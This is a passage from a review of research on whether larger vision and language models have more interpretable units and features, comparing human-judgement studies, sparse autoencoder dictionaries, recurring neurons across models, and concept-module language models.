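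Dreyer and colleagues applied these measures to the penultimate layer of several popular ImageNet models. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks generally scored lower on interpretability. The narrow ResNet-18 had more polysemantic units, which the team attributes to the network having too few units for its features. The larger ResNet-101 had more redundancy, with several units responding to similar things. A ResNet-50 trained more extensively had clearer units than the standard version.

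This is more direct evidence about size than the 835-model ranking, because ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 belong to the same family. It supports the superposition argument, at least for one layer of a few networks.

### Why the two measures disagree

The choice of layer is one likely reason. The MIS ranking averages over nearly the whole network, while SemanticLens examined only the layer just before the output, where units can specialise in particular classes. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat. The standard ResNet-50 has a unit for mop-like textures that it uses to recognise both Komondors and mops, but the version with more training has a unit specifically for Komondors. A unit whose top images all show one breed of dog will have high clarity. If training makes the last layers more specific to classes and the middle layers harder to interpret,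 both papers could be right.

But layers cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the units that the 2024 team chose for their large drops during training are in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, immediately before the layer that SemanticLens examined.

The two measures also define similarity differently. DreamSim is meant to capture whether images look alike, and CLIP mainly captures what they show. The top images of a unit that detects blue might include sky, fish and cars. These should be easy to match by colour, which would raise the MIS, but they show different things, so clarity should be low. This would explain why simple early features do well on the MIS and class-specific ones do well on clarity, though neither paper tests this by applying both measures to the same units.

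*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does make such a comparison, using two other measures on the vision model DINO and a set of bird photographs. One measure was a monosemanticity score. For the other, a language model described each feature and then used the description to predict its activations. DINO's own units scored higher on monosemanticity than features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, but lower on the language-model test. On both measures, the highest scores came from layers before the final one. A ranking based on one layer and one measure can therefore change if a different layer or measure is used.

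SemanticLens and the MIS give more similar results for vision transformers. Transformers had lower clarity than ResNets in SemanticLens, and both transformers from the 2023 study had a lower MIS than its ResNets. Elimination cannot explain the SemanticLens result, because clarity is calculated without weakly activating images. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the activation function is the cause. ResNets use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so a high activation tends to indicate one specific pattern, while many transformers use functions that make it easier to mix several signals in one unit. However, the cropping method did not work for transformers, so the team used a rougher one. Rougher crops contain more background, which could lower clarity for reasons unrelated to the units.

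Dreyer and colleagues also changed how networks are trained. Drop-out, which randomly switches off units during training, made the units of a VGG-13 network clearer but more redundant, and had little effect on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. A sparsity penalty, which adds the size of the units' activations to the error that training minimises, worked better, making units clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. In the 2023 data, sparser units were at most slightly easier for people to understand, but that study compared units in networks that had already been trained. The penalty changes what the network learns, and it improved interpretability without making the network larger.

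## Whether it holds for other features and for models trained to be interpretable

Most of the evidence so far concerns single units in models that were not trained to be interpretable. Scale could still make other parts of a network easier to understand, or it could help when interpretability is one of the training goals.

### Whether features line up with units

Zimmermann and colleagues defended their focus on single units by noting that participants beat chance, though they conceded that features could still be encoded in other ways. This defence is weak because participants would probably beat chance even if the network spread its features over several units. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, for example, a unit's top images would mostly show the one feature it responds to fully, so people could usually pick the right query. They would do worse with less extreme queries,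 where the two features it responds to more weakly account for more of the activation. Scores fell steeply in the 2023 study's harder trials, though that has other possible explanations.

Superposition also makes it risky to compare models by their units. A larger model might represent features that are easier to understand than a smaller model's but spread each one over more units, so its units might not score any better. To check this, researchers have to recover the features themselves.

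### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations of one layer. Suppose the layer has 768 units, so each patch of an image produces a list of 768 numbers. The first half of the autoencoder turns this list into one with perhaps 7,680 entries and sets all but a few dozen of them to zero. The second half stores one direction in the layer's activation space for each entry. It multiplies each direction by its entry and adds up the results to rebuild the original 768 numbers. Training adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt numbers as close to the originals as possible.

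The limit on nonzero entries separates the features. If cats and cars activate the same unit but rarely appear together, having one entry for cats and another for cars rebuilds the activations with the fewest nonzero entries. Each entry is then a candidate feature, and researchers can rank images by its value as they would by a unit's activation. The full set of directions is called a dictionary.

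### Whether people find these features clearer than units

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of units with other directions, without new participants, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They studied one early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. They scored each unit or direction by the average similarity of the five images that activate it most strongly. Features from a sparse autoencoder scored higher than units, and K-means clustering, which groups images with similar activations and uses each group's centre as a direction, scored higher still.

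They also added the activations of pairs of units. Most pairs were less interpretable than the better of their two units, but a good fraction were more interpretable, as one would expect if some features are spread over several units. But clusters were also more interpretable than units within untrained networks, which have not learned any features, so some of the clusters' advantage must come from the clustering or the images.

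Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran tests with people in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They took 80 units each from ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and paired every unit with a dictionary feature. To find the feature, they collected the 300 images that activated the unit most and used non-negative matrix factorization to split the layer's activations for these images into ten patterns. They kept the pattern that was most often the strongest. The factorization resembles a sparse autoencoder but doesn't allow negative amounts of a pattern.

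Participants did the same task as in the 2023 study, with natural images only. In a second version, the weakly activating images came from the same or related ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, which made it harder to answer by elimination. The team says this only partly solved the problem. In total, 392 people completed the experiments.

| Model and task | Units (% correct) | Dictionary features (% correct) |
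|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 77.1 | 81.5 |

Dictionary features were easier to interpret than units in every comparison. The method may favour the features somewhat, because the units were a random sample while each feature was the most common of ten patterns, and common patterns may be easier to recognise. But the features affected the models' decisions at least as much as the units did, so they were not simply clear patterns that the models don't use.

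ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were about equal when participants judged units, but ResNet-50 led by 3.6 points when they judged dictionary features. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet-50. They measured how concentrated each dictionary direction is, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all units) to 1 (a single unit), and found an average of 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. The evidence for ResNet-50's lead is not very strong, because the reported p-value of 0.016 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03.

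This result is a problem for the 2023 study's method, but it doesn't suggest that scale helps. VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 26 million, so switching to dictionary features favoured the smaller model.

### Six vision transformers

In the 2026 study that included the control with uninformative images, Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, are supervised classifiers, and ViT-B has about four times as many parameters as ViT-S. The other four are the same size as ViT-B and are foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions.

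For each of 559 images, the team selected the three features in each model's last layer that contributed most to the classification, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Participants saw a synthetic image for a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it is active in each photograph. The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, who did one of two tasks.

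In the first task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. The score depends on how active the feature is there compared with the rest of the image, and a click on a spot of average activation scores 50. If the average lies at the 70th percentile of the heatmap, for example, a click at the 91st percentile scores 50 + 50 × (91 − 70)/(100 − 70), or 85.

In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words. The team measured how plausible each description was by using CLIP to compare it with crops of the nine photographs, and measured agreement by comparing different people's descriptions of the same feature. Neither task includes weakly activating images, so participants cannot answer by elimination.

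| Model | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on every measure. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to the results, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicking and agreement.

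The gap on the clicking task depends partly on how the heatmaps are made. When the team rescored the same clicks using heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The descriptions are therefore important evidence that the supervised models are clearer.

Only the comparison between ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S tests the effect of parameter count. ViT-B did better on clicking and agreement but not on plausibility. This is mild evidence that size can help, and it comes from features that the 2023 study could not measure. However, the team reports significance tests comparing ViT-B with the foundation models, not with ViT-S, and ViT-B's autoencoder had twice as many features as ViT-S's.

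The foundation models were trained on far more images than supervised classifiers usually are, yet their features were harder to understand, so more data evidently did not guarantee clearer features. The extra data may not have made the features less clear, though, because the training objectives also differed. Colin and colleagues chose the features that mattered most for sorting images into ImageNet categories, which may have favoured the supervised models. Because five of the six models are the same size, the researchers leave open whether the difference would persist or reverse in larger models.

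They also conclude that interpretability is "orthogonal" to capability, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the clicking score was −0.48, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are consistent with anything from a strong trade-off to a moderate benefit. All the correlations with classification and segmentation (labelling each pixel of an image) were negative, and the strongest was −0.77.

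### Features that are active in one place

The best predictor of interpretability was locality, the degree to which a feature's activation is confined to a small part of the image. Models with more local features scored higher on clicking (correlation of 0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). The 2023 study, by contrast, found no reliable relation between local contrast and how well people understood a unit.

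The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. The 2023 study compared units within each model, whereas Colin and colleagues compared averages across six models, which may differ in many other ways. Their participants also saw heatmaps, on which a small bright area shows exactly what to look at. Participants in the 2023 study saw only whole images and had to find the relevant part themselves.

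Heatmaps also directly affect two of the three scores. The clicking score comes from a heatmap, and the plausibility score uses crops around the heatmap's peak, which are more likely to show all of a small feature. The third score, agreement between descriptions, does not use a heatmap, and its correlation with locality is the weakest of the three, with a p-value of 0.048.

DINOv3 gives some reason to think that training can change locality. Its training objective explicitly encourages local features, and it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on clicking. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is promising but not controlled.

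### Units that recur in different models

An average can hide opposite trends among a model's units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) looks for such trends by separating "Rosetta Neurons", units that recur in independently trained models, from the rest.

For the vision models, they generated 50,000 images with one model and passed them through another. They then correlated the activations of every unit in the first model with those of every unit in the second, location by location. Two units count as a match if each is the other's most correlated unit. The models have about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, a range that starts roughly where the 2023 study's ended.

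The number of recurring units grew in proportion to the total number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. From the smallest models to the largest, the total grew about 15-fold, from 40,000 to 600,000. The number of recurring units therefore grew only about four- to sevenfold, and their share fell by more than half.

The team then gave the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a unit most, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. In larger models, GPT-5.4 judged that a single feature explained a larger share of the recurring units and a smaller share of the others. The trend appeared in OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image-generating models, though the paper shows the rates only in graphs. In a separate check on one small model, GPT-5.4 used the same kind of information to predict which new images would activate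 a unit, and was right 79 percent of the time. This shows that its judgements carry information, but it doesn't show that people would agree with them.

Dravid and colleagues explain the split with a model of how a network might divide limited capacity among its features. In this model, *s*ᵣ is how cleanly some unit isolates the *r*-th most useful feature, and the value of that feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. The network maximises the sum of r^(−β) × log(1 + *s*ᵣ), while the sum of all the *s*ᵣ cannot exceed a limit proportional to the number of units, *N*. Because of the logarithm, the more cleanly a feature is already isolated, the less the network gains from isolating it further.

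The best solution is *s*ᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than *N*. Adding units therefore isolates some new features and makes the already isolated ones cleaner, but a growing share of units represents mixtures of features. This does not rule out that a large enough network would have a unit for every feature, because the derivation assumes that networks of every size have more features than units.

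None of this contradicts the 2023 claim, which concerns units drawn at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that as models get larger, recurring units fall from 30 to 10 percent of all units, while the share of them that are clear rises from 60 to 90 percent. If the share of clear units among the rest falls from 30 to 25 percent, the overall share of clear units drops from 39 to about 32 percent, even though the recurring units have improved. A researcher who can find the recurring units would still benefit from scale, because a larger model has more of them in total.

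DINOv3 was an exception, as its number of recurring units did not rise steadily with size. The team tentatively attributes this to extra constraints that DINOv3's developers placed on its internal activations during training. If so, the effect of scale depends on how a model is trained.

### Models trained to be interpretable

The 2023 paper's title says that scale *alone* does not help, so scale may still help when combined with a suitable training method. Dreyer and colleagues used a sparsity penalty to make units clearer without enlarging the network, but they did not study how the penalty's effect changes with network size. The most direct evidence on combining scale with such training comes from language models, in Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026).

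Guide Labs labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. It placed a "concept module" between the main body of the network and the final layer, which predicts words. The module rewrites the network's internal representation as the sum of three parts: the labelled concepts, further concepts that the model discovers, and a remainder. Because the final layer is linear, the score of every possible next word is also an exact sum of three contributions, one from each part.

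Four measures track how well this works: how accurately the module detects the labelled concepts, how separate it keeps known and discovered concepts, how much of each prediction passes through concepts instead of the remainder, and whether the words a concept promotes match its human-written label. All four improved as training compute increased about a thousandfold. When the team examined parameters and data individually, adding parameters mainly improved detection and separation, while adding data mainly improved the match with human labels.

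The team also used the smaller models to forecast the results for Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Three of the four measures were close to the forecast, and the separation of concepts was better than predicted. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on the same work, that the concept module reduces performance slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

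These results show that scale can improve properties that developers build into training, but it is less clear whether it improves people's understanding of the models. The four measures assess the concept module, and none tests whether a person can predict what the model will do. Some of the improvement is also unsurprising, because the training objective rewards detecting concepts and larger models usually do better at whatever they are trained to do. Ordinary models have no concept module to measure, so the trends cannot show how much clearer these models are than ordinary ones. The module also leaves the main body of the network unexplained, including how the network detects which concepts are present. Guide Labs has an interest in the result, since it developed both the method and the model.

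### From vision units to language models

The 2023 scores provide little evidence about large language models. The networks in that study were far smaller, and its task relies on people being able to compare nine photographs at a glance. A unit in a language model responds to words in context, so participants in an equivalent task would have to read and compare many passages.

The superposition argument carries over better because it doesn't depend on images. Dravid and colleagues found the same split in language models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They measured how strongly a unit's output favours a small set of words. As models grew, recurring units became more selective by this measure, while the average for the other units stayed near zero.

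Some recurring units are very specific. The team used one from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to pick out JavaScript functions from code in several programming languages. It had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98 out of 1. A non-recurring unit that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09.

But even a complete list of clear units would not explain how a language model combines them to produce an answer.
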